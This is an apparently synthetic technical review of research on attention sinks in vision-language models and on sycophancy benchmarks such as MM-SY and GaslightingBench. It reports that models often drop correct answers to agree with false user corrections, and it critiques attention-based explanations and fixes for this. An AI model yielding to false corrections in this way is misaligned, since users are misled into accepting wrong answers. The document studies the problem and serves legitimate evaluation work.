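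Editing the image sinks' keys gives evidence that the direction of those keys causes the sinks to draw attention. On 20 images in Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the keys cut the sinks' share of attention to the image from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Copying the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens raised their share from about zero to 97%, whereas a random key of the same length gave them 4%.

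### Removing the sinks with a key edit

To remove sinks without changing anything else, Zhang and colleagues edit the keys of the suspect tokens as follows:

1. Find the text sink, which is the text token that receives the most question attention at a middle layer.
2. At each layer and for each set of keys, flag the image tokens whose cosine with the text sink's key exceeds 0.5.
3. If more than 2% of the image tokens qualify, leave the layer alone, because the alignment then belongs to the image as a whole.
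4. Measure how far each flagged key extends along the text sink's direction, and shift it so that it extends only as far as the median image key.

If u is a vector of length 1 in the text sink's direction, the last step is:

new key = key − (key's component along u − median component of the image keys along u) × u

The queries and values stay the same, so a flagged token keeps its content and loses only the extra attention it attracted. Its key's component along the text sink's direction is set to the median instead of zero because Pixtral's image keys mostly point away from that sink. A key with no component in that direction would still stand out among them and attract attention.

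The table shows the effect on V* in the four models that have attention sinks and use full attention, where every layer can attend to the whole sequence.

| Model | Text sink's share of question attention | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 → 0.65 | 71% → 68% | 94% |
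| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 50% → 50% | 97% |

The text sink gained 0.10 to 0.21 of the question's attention, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The model's probabilities for the first token of its answer also barely changed, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.001 to 0.004, where zero means the distributions are identical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks borrow their attention from the text sink and that the model does not "see" them.

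Softmax accounts for part of the attention the text sink gains from other tokens. When one token's score falls, all the other weights in that head rise by the same factor, so the largest share of the freed attention goes to whichever other token already has the most. In these models that is usually the text sink.

The answers stay the same because the sinks contribute so little to the attention output. At the layer where they are strongest, they receive 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the output's size. Their value vectors are less than a tenth of the typical length and point in a similar direction to the text sink's.

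The attention map changes much more than the answers do. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never inside the target's box. Afterwards, it was inside the box in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. This happened only because the sinks no longer outranked the target, which had gained no attention.

Removing attention sinks can make small models less accurate. Qwen3-VL-2B has few sinks to remove, and its accuracy on V* fell from 68% to 61% because the edit created a new concentration of attention in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to about its original level.

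### Gemma-4, which uses its sinks

Most layers of Gemma-4 can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, called a sliding window. When the prompt contains a large image, the text sink falls outside the question's window, and a few image tokens absorb the attention instead. Zhang and colleagues shrank the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. The image's share of question attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image took 37–49%. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, so the test did not isolate the effect of the window.

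Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and their contribution is about as large as the layer's whole attention output. Removing that contribution substantially changes the output's direction. The key edit didn't remove the concentration of attention, and it raised the KL divergence to 0.53 in Gemma-4-12B, over a hundred times the level in the full-attention models. Accuracy fell by no more than three points, so the evidence that Gemma-4 uses its sinks is mainly the changed output, not wrong answers. On a different set of high-resolution images, the same edit hardly changed the output distribution, and the researchers have not explained why.

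A token that receives heavy attention but is irrelevant to the question can have almost no effect in one model and be important in another. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

### Whether sink attention is worth redistributing

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attention on sinks could be put to use elsewhere in the image. They took the attention on image tokens flagged as sinks and spread it over the remaining image tokens, in proportion to what those already had. Attention to the target object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, whether they redistributed attention in every head or only in heads with most of their attention on the image.

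This conflicts less directly with the gains Kang and colleagues reported than it seems to. V* has only 191 questions, so one percentage point is about two answers, and many of the earlier gains were around a point. The earlier method also moved attention from text sinks, which hold far more of it, and it used older models on a wide range of benchmarks. Moving more attention might also explain why redistribution in every head destroyed LLaVA's answers but did little harm in the newer models. Both groups agree that sinks themselves contribute little in models with full attention, but they disagree about whether more attention on the rest of the image improves answers.

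A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models often miss fine details because the image tokens never contained them, in which case attention can't recover them. They used the cleaned attention map to choose a region, cropped it from the original photograph, and inserted the crop as a second image when the model became uncertain. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average across ten models and four benchmarks. The gain was largest where the model had first received the picture at reduced resolution.

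*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied audio-visual models, supports the idea that sinks do harm. They convert the hidden states of image tokens into words at each layer and look for heavily attended tokens that keep giving the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet". They say this finds irrelevant tokens more precisely than the rule of Kang and colleagues. When models describing photographs named objects that weren't there, a larger share of their image attention was on these tokens, but this is only a correlation. Their remedy cut the proportion of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with an invented object from 48.2% to 18.2%. However, it adds attention to every image token in selected heads, including the meaningless ones, so the improvement doesn't show that taking attention away from sinks helps.

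### What sinks do to a measured shift

The key edit moved between 0.10 and 0.21 of the question's attention to a text token and left almost every answer the same. A researcher who measured only the totals for image and text would have seen a large shift from image to text, and might have blamed the false claim if they knew the prompt was misleading.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the text sink gets 0.57 of question attention. If we assume the image gets 0.15 in total and visual sinks take 66% of that, the visual sinks hold about 0.10 and the rest of the image gets about 0.05. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the 0.57 is an average over several layers and the 66% comes from one layer. The table shows two hypothetical changes, each starting from these figures.

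| | Text sink | Other text | Visual sinks | Rest of image | Visual attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Visual sinks lose half to the text sink | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rest of image loses half to other text | 0.57 | 0.305 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

In the second row, the visual share falls by a third, although attention to the picture's content is unchanged. In the third row, attention to that content falls by half, but the visual share falls by only a sixth, which is half the drop in the second row.

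Text sinks also affect estimates of how much a longer prompt dilutes the image's share of attention. In a prompt with 100 text tokens, one of them a sink, the average text token might get 0.0085 of the attention, or only 0.0028 if the sink is excluded. Adding a false claim of 16 ordinary tokens would then lower the image's share by about 4%, but an estimate based on the average that includes the sink would be 12%. A researcher who used that estimate could mistake a real effect of the false claim for dilution.

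Per-token ratios have a similar problem. If the same image has 3,000 tokens, the Modality Dominance Index is 170. Excluding the text sink lowers it to 57, but excluding the visual sinks as well brings it back to 166. Excluding the sinks in only one modality can therefore distort the comparison more than excluding none.

In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, the sinks appear about halfway through the network and largely disappear in the last layer, so a measurement at the last layer may miss them.

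Removing every heavily attended token from the totals is unsafe because it can also remove attention to the object the question is about. In the three models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the image tokens above the 100-times threshold were inside the target's box. Separating sinks from content requires the keys or the hidden states, and in a model like Gemma-4 the value vectors as well.

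## A user rejects a correct answer: the study that linked deference to late-layer visual attention

The idea that models defer because their later layers attend too little to the image comes largely from a study by Li and colleagues, posted in October 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They built MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for vision-language models, according to *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a later study of models that write out their reasoning. The ten models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations behind current ones, so the rates below are a poor guide to how often today's models give in. The explanation matters more because it isn't tied to those models.

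### The test

MM-SY has 1,500 questions about photographs, 150 in each of ten categories such as colour, counting, sport and whether an object is present. The questions come from an existing set of simple questions with uncontroversial answers. The model first picks one of four options, and the user then pushes for a particular wrong one. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model's second answer is the option the user pushed for.

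The user's message comes in three tones. In the suggestive tone, the user calls the answer worth considering and asks whether the model has thought about another option. In the euphemistic tone, the user apologises and says the answer may be mistaken. In the strong tone, the user calls the answer completely wrong and demands a change. ChatGPT drafted the messages, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones.

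The table gives the results in percent, with the most sycophantic model first.

| Model | First answer correct | Suggestive | Euphemistic | Strong | Average sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | 93 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| InternVL-1.5-2B | 93 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 98.1 | 80.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78 | 87.0 | 25.7 | 93.7 | 68.8 |
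| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 87 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemini | 75 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-7B | 94 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 47.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4V | 89 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 39.4 |
| BLIP-2-2.7B | 72 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-1.8B | 91 | 33.3 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 28.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 gave in almost every time, and slightly more often to a gentle suggestion than to a flat demand. Gemini and GPT-4V gave in more often to the demand. High accuracy didn't prevent this, since the two InternVL models answered 93% of the questions correctly and then abandoned most of those answers. In both model families with two sizes, the larger model gave in more often. Repeating the demand for up to five rounds raised the rate by less than five points in the three models Li and colleagues tested this way.

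InstructBLIP adds instruction tuning, which is training on examples of following requests, to BLIP-2, and its sycophancy rate is 30 points higher. Li and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning leads a model to confuse helping a user with agreeing. They also point out that LLaVA-1.5 is sycophantic even though it builds on a language model trained without reinforcement learning from human ratings, so that method, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, can't be a necessary cause.

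Li and colleagues define the sycophancy rate for questions the model first got right, but the published rates all move in steps of 1/150, so every question in a category seems to count. LLaVA-1.5 gets about 15% of the questions wrong at first, so the researchers either wrote the correct answer into the conversation on the model's behalf or counted questions it had got wrong. The rate is therefore not an exact measure of deference. This hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5, which must have given in on about 94% of the questions it got right even if it gave in on every one it got wrong. The uncertainty is larger for models with lower rates.

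### Attention in models trained to resist

Li and colleagues then trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 to reject false corrections and accept true ones. The fine-tuned version learned from 1,000 invented conversations showing this behavior, mixed into the model's ordinary training data of about 664,000 examples. The preference-trained version learned from 10,000 such conversations through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. They also tried telling the original model to be confident and stand up for what is right.

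The table shows how the versions behaved. The last column covers a harder test, in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user says so without giving the right one.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | First answer correct | Accepts a false correction | Accepts a true correction | Finds the right answer when told only that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
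| Told to be confident | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| Preference-trained | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

(The paper's appendix breaks these sycophancy rates down by category, and the breakdown averages 97.0%, 17.8% and 6.4% for the original, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions. The order is the same, but the sizes of the drops are approximate.)

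To see what had changed inside the model, Li and colleagues ran the original and the two trained versions on 800 new conversations in which the user pushes for a wrong answer. They measured each version's per-token ratio of image to text attention in every layer. Up to layer 15, the three versions had similar ratios, though the original's was slightly higher in a few layers. After layer 15, both trained versions gave the image relatively more attention than the original, and the preference-trained version gave it the most. Total attention on the image followed a similar pattern.

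All three versions read the same prompts, so a difference in text length can't explain the result, as it could if a short prompt were compared with a longer one. But Li and colleagues do not state whether the start token and the system prompt count as text, which token's attention they read, or how they combine the heads. If the start token counts, an attention sink may make up much of the denominator, and the ratio could rise because attention left the sink. The plot of total attention can't rule this out, since attention leaving a text sink can also raise the image's total.

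Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, at each layer to predict from the last token's hidden state whether the model would give in. By layer 11 the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.65 for all three versions. In later layers they did better on the trained versions, peaking at layer 31 with 0.745 for the fine-tuned one and 0.754 for the preference-trained one. The researchers infer that the ability to resist is mainly in the higher layers.

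That inference rests on few cases. If the 800 test conversations resemble the benchmark, the original model resisted in only about 43 of them, and the preference-trained model gave in on about 43. With so few cases in one class, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.045, so a gap of 0.1 between two probes is only suggestive.

### Whether the trained models look harder at the image

In their introduction, Li and colleagues call it "a clear conclusion" that a lack of attention to the image in high layers results in sycophancy. In the abstract listed for the conference version, *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2025), they say only that this lack of attention "may contribute" to sycophancy.

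The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The attention experiment compares three models, all under pressure, and shows that training changed attention and behaviour together. Either change could have caused the other, or training could have produced both independently. The experiment doesn't compare one model with and without the false claim, so it can't show that the claim lowered attention to the image. It also doesn't compare conversations where a model gave in with those where it held firm. Li and colleagues could have made this second comparison, because their probe sorted the same 800 conversations by outcome, but they reported only hidden states that way.

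A model can also resist the user's objection without using the image. The conversation already contains the correct letter from the model's first answer, which it can repeat.

The preference-trained version behaves much as if it had learned to keep its first answer almost regardless of whether it was right. It refused 94.6% of false corrections but also 98.3% of true ones, although the training objective gave equal weight to accepting true corrections. This version also had the most late-layer attention on the image. If the extra attention had led it to check the image, it should have accepted true corrections more often than false ones.

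The difference between those two acceptance rates is a rough measure of whether a model can tell a good correction from a bad one. It was 4.0 points for the original, 16.7 for the fine-tuned version and −3.7 for the preference-trained version. The order is different for late attention, with the preference-trained version first, the fine-tuned version second and the original last. The measure is less reliable if the true corrections come only on questions the model first got wrong, because those questions are harder and a model might fail to recognise the right answer however closely it attended to the image.

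A second model, InternVL-1.5-26B, accepted 90.6% of false corrections and 98.6% of true ones before training. After fine-tuning it accepted 18.2% and 19.2%, so it rejected most corrections and barely distinguished true ones from false ones. After preference training it accepted 13.2% and 29.7%. Preference training therefore worked better than fine-tuning, the opposite of the LLaVA-1.5 result, which makes it even harder to say what such training does. Li and colleagues did not report attention for the InternVL versions, so their evidence linking resistance to late-layer attention comes only from LLaVA-1.5.

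### Raising attention to the image directly

To test whether attention causes the behaviour, Li and colleagues changed the attention themselves, without any training. In a chosen range of layers they raised the raw score e of every image token before softmax:

new score = e + λ × |e|

The strength λ was 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.4 for BLIP-2 and 1.1 for InstructBLIP. Scores for text tokens stayed the same, so softmax gave the image a larger share of the attention.

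The boost grows with a score's distance from zero, whether or not the token is relevant. With λ at 0.9, an image token with a score of 2 rises to 3.8 and one with a score of −2 rises to −0.2. Both gain 1.8, which multiplies their weight relative to the text by about six. The method also shrinks the differences between tokens with negative scores. A token at −1 has about 20 times the weight of a token at −4, but the boost raises their scores to −0.1 and −0.4, which reduces the ratio to about 1.35. With λ at 1.1, the value for InstructBLIP, the order reverses. The token at −4 rises to 0.4 and the token at −1 to 0.1, so the less relevant token gets more attention.

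The results, in percent, depend heavily on which layers receive the boost.

| Model and layers changed | First answer correct | Accepts a false correction | Accepts a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, all 32 | 23.3 | 39.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| BLIP-2, none | 71.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
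| BLIP-2, all 32 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| BLIP-2, 1–16 | 62.9 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-2, 16–32 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| InstructBLIP, none | 78.0 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructBLIP, all 32 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| InstructBLIP, 1–16 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 11.0 |
| InstructBLIP, 16–32 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 62.0 |

When the boost covered all layers of LLaVA-1.5, the model's first answer was right 23.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Its lower sycophancy therefore doesn't show that it saw the image better, because it could no longer answer questions about the image. The flattening may have contributed to this loss of accuracy, since spreading attention evenly over the image tokens also did great damage in Wang and Li's test.

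Li and colleagues rely on the result of boosting visual attention in layers 16 to 32. With the boost, LLaVA-1.5 gave in to false corrections 30.2 points less often, and its first answers improved by 3.6 points. But it also accepted true corrections 31.6 points less often. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points, so the model became less willing to revise its answers but no better at judging when it should.

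The simplest explanation is that the model became less responsive to the user. The extra weight on the image has to come from the text, which includes the user's second message. Weakening that message would weaken true and false corrections alike, and the model did accept fewer of both. InstructBLIP's acceptance of the two kinds of correction also fell, by 9.2 and 9.4 points, and its first-answer accuracy fell by 8.3 points. BLIP-2 came closest to the desired pattern. With all layers boosted, it accepted fewer false corrections and slightly more true ones, but its first-answer accuracy fell by 10 points.

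One result does favour Li and colleagues' interpretation. When the user says only that the answer is wrong, the model has no suggested option to agree with and must find a better answer itself. After the boost in layers 16 to 32, LLaVA-1.5 corrected its answer 10.3% of the time, up from 3.0%, and InstructBLIP 15.2%, up from 2.7%. BLIP-2's rate fell from 11.2% to 2.8%. The gains could mean that the models used the image better, or only that they switched answers more often, since a model that always dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models switched to another wrong option, which would help to decide between these explanations.

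A control that raised the attention scores of random text tokens, or of the model's own first answer, would also help. If it reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, the effect would have little to do with vision. Boosting the late layers barely changed LLaVA-1.5's average over six general tests, from 61.6 to 61.4, but lowered its score on POPE, the object benchmark, from 85.9 to 83.8, which is odd for a method meant to make the model attend to what is in the picture.

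### Comparisons with and without the pressure

Other studies have since compared the same models under neutral and sycophantic prompts, which Li and colleagues did not do. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) measured the share of the output tokens' attention that falls on the video in models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, sycophantic prompts lowered this share by about 0.019 in the base models, with a similar drop in every layer, and by about 0.053 in the instruction-tuned models. The first six layers of the instruction-tuned models showed almost no drop, but by layer 27 the drop had reached about 0.15.

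Extra words in the prompt could produce the small, even drop in the base models. The late-layer drop in the tuned models is harder to explain by length alone, and it appears in the part of the network where Li and colleagues found their difference. It also fits the higher sycophancy rate of InstructBLIP compared with BLIP-2. Even under neutral prompts, the ratio of attention on the video to attention on the claim was 17.7 in base Qwen2, but only 5.6 after instruction tuning and 3.9 in tuned Qwen2.5. The researchers call these measurements correlational and say that showing causation would need interventions such as blocking the attention.

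In medical models the shift occurs in somewhat earlier layers. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compares cooperative prompts with seven types of pressure and finds that attention moves from visual evidence towards words carrying social cues, most strongly in layers 10 to 25. Some of this shift is unavoidable if the cooperative prompts contain fewer such words, because a model can't attend to words that aren't there. The paper's remedy, VIPER, brought attention back towards its level without pressure, but this again changes the model's attention and behaviour together.

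Pi and colleagues, whose before-and-after figures showed text losing less attention than the image, also tested models with the images replaced by written descriptions containing the facts needed to answer. The models then changed their answers considerably less often under pressure, and in most cases were more accurate. So pressure changes a model's answer more easily when the facts come from an image than when they come from text. Low attention to the image could cause this, but so could uncertainty about what the image shows, which a written description removes.

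### Training on the words that need the image

In 2026 a different kind of training raised both visual attention and resistance to misleading text, this time without teaching the model to refuse anything. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, start from the observation that many training examples for vision-language models can be answered without the picture. They measure how much the picture helps with each example:

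visual information gain = loss on the answer without the image − loss on the answer with the image

The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the words of the correct answer, so a large gain means the image made those words much easier to predict. A heavily blurred copy of the picture stands in for the missing image. For a sentence about a white cat beside its bowl, the gain was 0.923 with the right photograph, 0.409 with a photograph of a cat that wasn't white and −0.520 with a photograph of a dog. The gain can also be calculated for each word. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "the" had a gain of 0.03.

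Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of picture-based examples with the highest gain and, within those, trained only on the words whose own gain passed the same threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left 38 million of 59 million answer tokens. The resulting model gave image tokens a larger share of its attention than the ordinary version did at every layer, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. The same happened with LLaVA-1.5-13B and with ShareGPT4V-7B, which has a similar design but was trained on more detailed captions.

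They then tested resistance to misleading text with a procedure from an earlier paper, *Words or Vision*, that pairs the picture with a description pointing to a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy with that description present.

| Model | Ordinary training | Selective training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 30.5% | 39.3% |

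Without the misleading text, the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 77.9% and 78.2% on the same questions. The selective training therefore had little effect on how well the model answered these questions, but it made the model much better at keeping its answers when the text was misleading. Even the better version lost 36 points when the misleading text was added.

This design avoids part of the objection to Li and colleagues' training. Its training data contained no conversations about standing firm, so the models weren't taught the behaviour that the test measures. The test conversations also contain no earlier answer to copy, so the gain can't come from a model simply repeating itself. All three models gained six to ten points, which is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

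The main problem remains, though, because Lee and Hwang also compare separately trained models whose attention and behaviour both changed. Their evidence is even less direct in one respect. They measured attention on ordinary photographs without misleading text, and resistance on a different set of questions, so we don't know how much attention the models gave the image while being misled. Lee and Hwang also trained a model on a random 70% of the examples. It scored worse on general benchmarks than the model trained on everything, but they didn't measure its attention or resistance, so it's unclear how much of either change comes from choosing examples that need the image.

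Lee and Hwang's comparisons with other methods are also relevant to the amplification test. PAI, the method on which Li and colleagues modelled their boost, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 52.9% to 35.5%, while accuracy on POPE fell from 87.1% to 85.8%. Raising attention to the image can evidently reduce some errors while slightly lowering accuracy elsewhere. Lee and Hwang did not run PAI on the misleading descriptions. The one method of that kind they did run there was VCD, which contrasts the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted one. It raised accuracy only from 32.1% to 33.5%.

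They also did not report what happens when the added description is true. A model that had learned to discount any text beside an image would also do better in their test, but it would do worse whenever the text was right, just as LLaVA-1.5 did worse with true corrections after the boost.

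## Two accounts that blame uninformative tokens for agreement

Li and colleagues argued that models give in because their later layers attend too little to the image. Two other groups suggest that the missing attention goes to attention sinks. Jiao and colleagues think sinks make a false statement more persuasive, so their method, GasEraser, moves attention from sinks to the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, think sinks in the system prompt draw attention from both the image and the user's question. The two accounts differ on what should happen if the freed attention goes to the question instead of the image.

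### A false statement after the first answer

GaslightingBench, the benchmark Jiao and colleagues use, has 1,287 samples in 20 categories. Each sample has an image, a multiple-choice question and a misleading statement. The benchmark comes from *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which found that both closed models, such as GPT-4o, and open models often give in to such statements.

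Jiao and colleagues first ask the question, then send the misleading statement and require the model to pick an option again. The original benchmark prompts lead to more open-ended replies in the second turn. Jiao and colleagues noticed that models resist the misleading statement better when they can answer freely, for instance by replying that it is wrong, so their own setup is harsher.

The table shows accuracy over all samples. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that GasEraser recovers.

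| Model | Before the statement | After it | After it, with GasEraser | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.25% | 24.71% | 43.28% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.89% | 19.81% | 35.60% | 34.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.90% | 33.40% | 41.49% | 18.6% |

Jiao and colleagues claim that GasEraser cuts LLaVA-1.5-7B's "misguidance rate" by 48.2%, which matches the 18.57 points the method recovers out of the 38.54 lost to the false statement. The model still loses about 20 points.

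These figures give only a lower bound on the rate of deference. LLaVA-1.5-7B must have changed at least 61% of its correct answers to wrong ones (38.54 / 63.25), and more if the statement also led it to correct some wrong answers. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) measures deference more directly, by challenging a model only after a correct answer and counting how often it switches to a wrong one.

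### How GasEraser moves the attention

Jiao and colleagues suppose that the words of a misleading statement attend mostly to irrelevant parts of the image, and that the deception is strongest when nothing counteracts the sinks. GasEraser changes the attention weights while the model runs, without any training:

1. Flag the sinks in both text and image with Kang and colleagues' rule, using dimensions 2624 and 3584 for InternVL2-8B.
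2. Choose the heads that attend to image content.
3. In those heads, multiply the weight on each text sink by 0.6, which frees 40% of it.
4. Set the weight on image sinks to zero, and divide the freed weight among the other image tokens in proportion to what they already have.

In an invented example, a chosen head puts 0.50 of its attention on text sinks, 0.20 on other text, 0.10 on image sinks and 0.20 on the rest of the image. The method moves 0.20 from the text sinks to the rest of the image, which then has 0.40. The attention on the words of the false statement doesn't change.

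The printed rule for choosing heads contradicts its description. For each head, Jiao and colleagues compute the attention on all image tokens together, and the fraction of it that falls on image sinks. With their settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the printed rule is:

keep the head if attention on the image ≤ 0.6 and sink fraction ≥ 0.005

This excludes the heads that attend most to the image and requires some attention on sinks. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim of avoiding heads that ignore the image or favour sinks, as Kang and colleagues did in the method that inspired GasEraser.

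The simplest explanation is that the printed formula swaps the two quantities. Swapping them back gives a sink fraction of at most 0.6 and attention on the image of at least 0.005, which fits both the description and the settings. If the experiments used the formula as printed, most of the "vision-centric" heads were not vision-centric, and the results need a different explanation.

### Which sinks matter

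Jiao and colleagues varied where the freed attention came from. The table shows accuracy after the misleading statement.

| Source of the freed attention | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.71% | 19.81% | 33.40% |
| Image sinks | 25.87% | 14.60% | 34.81% |
| Text sinks | 43.28% | 35.60% | 40.33% |
| Both | 43.50% | 32.78% | 41.19% |

(InternVL2-8B's figures here differ slightly from the 41.49% in the main results.)

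If misleading words deceive the model because they attend to irrelevant image regions, moving that attention to the relevant regions should help. Doing so improved results by about one point in two models but worsened them by five in the third. We would expect this if image sinks contribute little, as Kang and colleagues found when masking them barely changed the answers.

Nearly all the gain comes from text sinks. Jiao and colleagues' explanation is that the harm comes from "gaslighting tokens", which are mostly text. But their rule flags tokens with large values in certain dimensions of the hidden state, whether or not those tokens are misleading. These are typically the start token, punctuation and line breaks. The start token can't contain anything about the false statement because it comes first. Jiao and colleagues do not list the flagged tokens, but most of them would probably also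 appear in a truthful conversation.

Another test counts against treating the sinks as the misleading words. Jiao and colleagues dropped the sink rule and took attention from all text tokens in the chosen heads, which does weaken the misleading words. LLaVA-1.5-7B then reached 37.45%, less than the 43.28% with sinks alone. This variant still recovered about two thirds of the full gain, so for LLaVA the choice of sinks matters less than raising attention to the image in the right heads. Using the sink rule in every head gave 24.86%, practically no gain. InternVL2-8B reached 36.68% with all text tokens, 41.49% with sinks alone, and 35.83% with the sink rule in every head.

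In the experiment on layers, gains were largest in the early part of the network, and editing the first 16 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B worked best. Jiao and colleagues infer that early visual processing is important for resisting deception. However, when Li and colleagues boosted attention to the image in the first 16 layers of the same model, it failed at ordinary questions. Their method, though, raised every image token's score in every head, while GasEraser edits selected heads and takes attention mainly from sinks.

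### The missing comparison

Jiao and colleagues support their claim that a misleading statement redirects attention with one illustration. In it, a token from a question attends to relevant and some irrelevant parts of an image, while the gaslighting tokens attend mainly to irrelevant parts. They don't measure this over the 1,287 samples or compare the false statement with a true one of the same length. A true statement might well produce the same pattern, since Kang and colleagues found that irrelevant patches attract attention from every word.

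*Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same five researchers, moves away from the original explanation. It describes sinks as local symptoms of a wider bias, in which text tokens attend to fixed image positions whatever the text is about. On this view, the bias weakens the evidence from the image, and the false statement separately makes the wrong answer seem more likely, without having to redirect any attention.

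The follow-up also tests a baseline that adds one sentence to the system prompt, warning that users may mislead and asking for answers based strictly on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score after the false statement from 24.71% to 33.89%, and LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 19.81% to 24.02%. With GasEraser added, the scores reached 40.95% and 30.58%. If those runs kept the extra sentence, as the paper's choice of baseline suggests, it accounts for more than half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's total gain and about 40% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's.

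In the original GasEraser experiments, accuracy before the misleading statement is identical to two decimal places with and without the method, probably because the first answers came from the unmodified model. The follow-up reports that first-answer accuracy fell from 63.25% to 61.07% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GaslightingBench. On three other benchmarks, the same model's average accuracy fell from 53.09% to 48.23% before the statement and rose from 26.14% to 33.34% after it. First-answer accuracy fell most on questions about diagrams, by seven points.

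The replacement that Jiao and colleagues propose in 2026, called SPAR, is in some ways better evidence about attention than GasEraser. It edits only the attention from text to image, in the first two layers:

1. Average each head's attention map over all text tokens, to estimate which image positions attract attention regardless of the words.
2. Subtract that average, scaled by how unusual each image token's hidden state is, from every text token's map, and set negative values to zero.
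3. Give back part of the removed attention to the image tokens that still have some, with a larger part if the remaining attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

SPAR's last step returns only a fraction of the attention removed earlier, so the method can't raise a text token's total attention on the image in those two layers and will normally lower it. Yet with SPAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 41.74% after the false statement, slightly above the 40.95% with GasEraser, and its first answers didn't get worse. A model can therefore become more resistant without giving the image a larger share of attention in the edited layers. Which image tokens receive the attention may matter more, although SPAR could also have changed the totals in later layers.

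None of these experiments includes a true correction, so the methods may only make the models less responsive to the user, as Li and colleagues' boost probably did.

When Jiao and colleagues changed the prompt and asked the models to judge whether the statement was correct or wrong, GasEraser added only 2.47 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.39 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.68 for InternVL2-8B. This gives some reason to doubt that the method helps the models see the picture, since that should also have helped them check a claim about it. InternVL2-8B had less room to improve because it already scored 70.57% on this task, but the two LLaVA models scored 42.91% and 50.81% without the method.

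The models in these tests are old, but newer ones can behave the same way. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tests models with similar false statements about videos. The open model Qwen3-VL fell from 65.79% to 23.68%, while Gemini-3-Pro fell only from 66.89% to 60.98%. Because Gemini-3-Pro is closed, outside researchers can't check whether its attention explains the difference.

### The system prompt and the habit of saying yes

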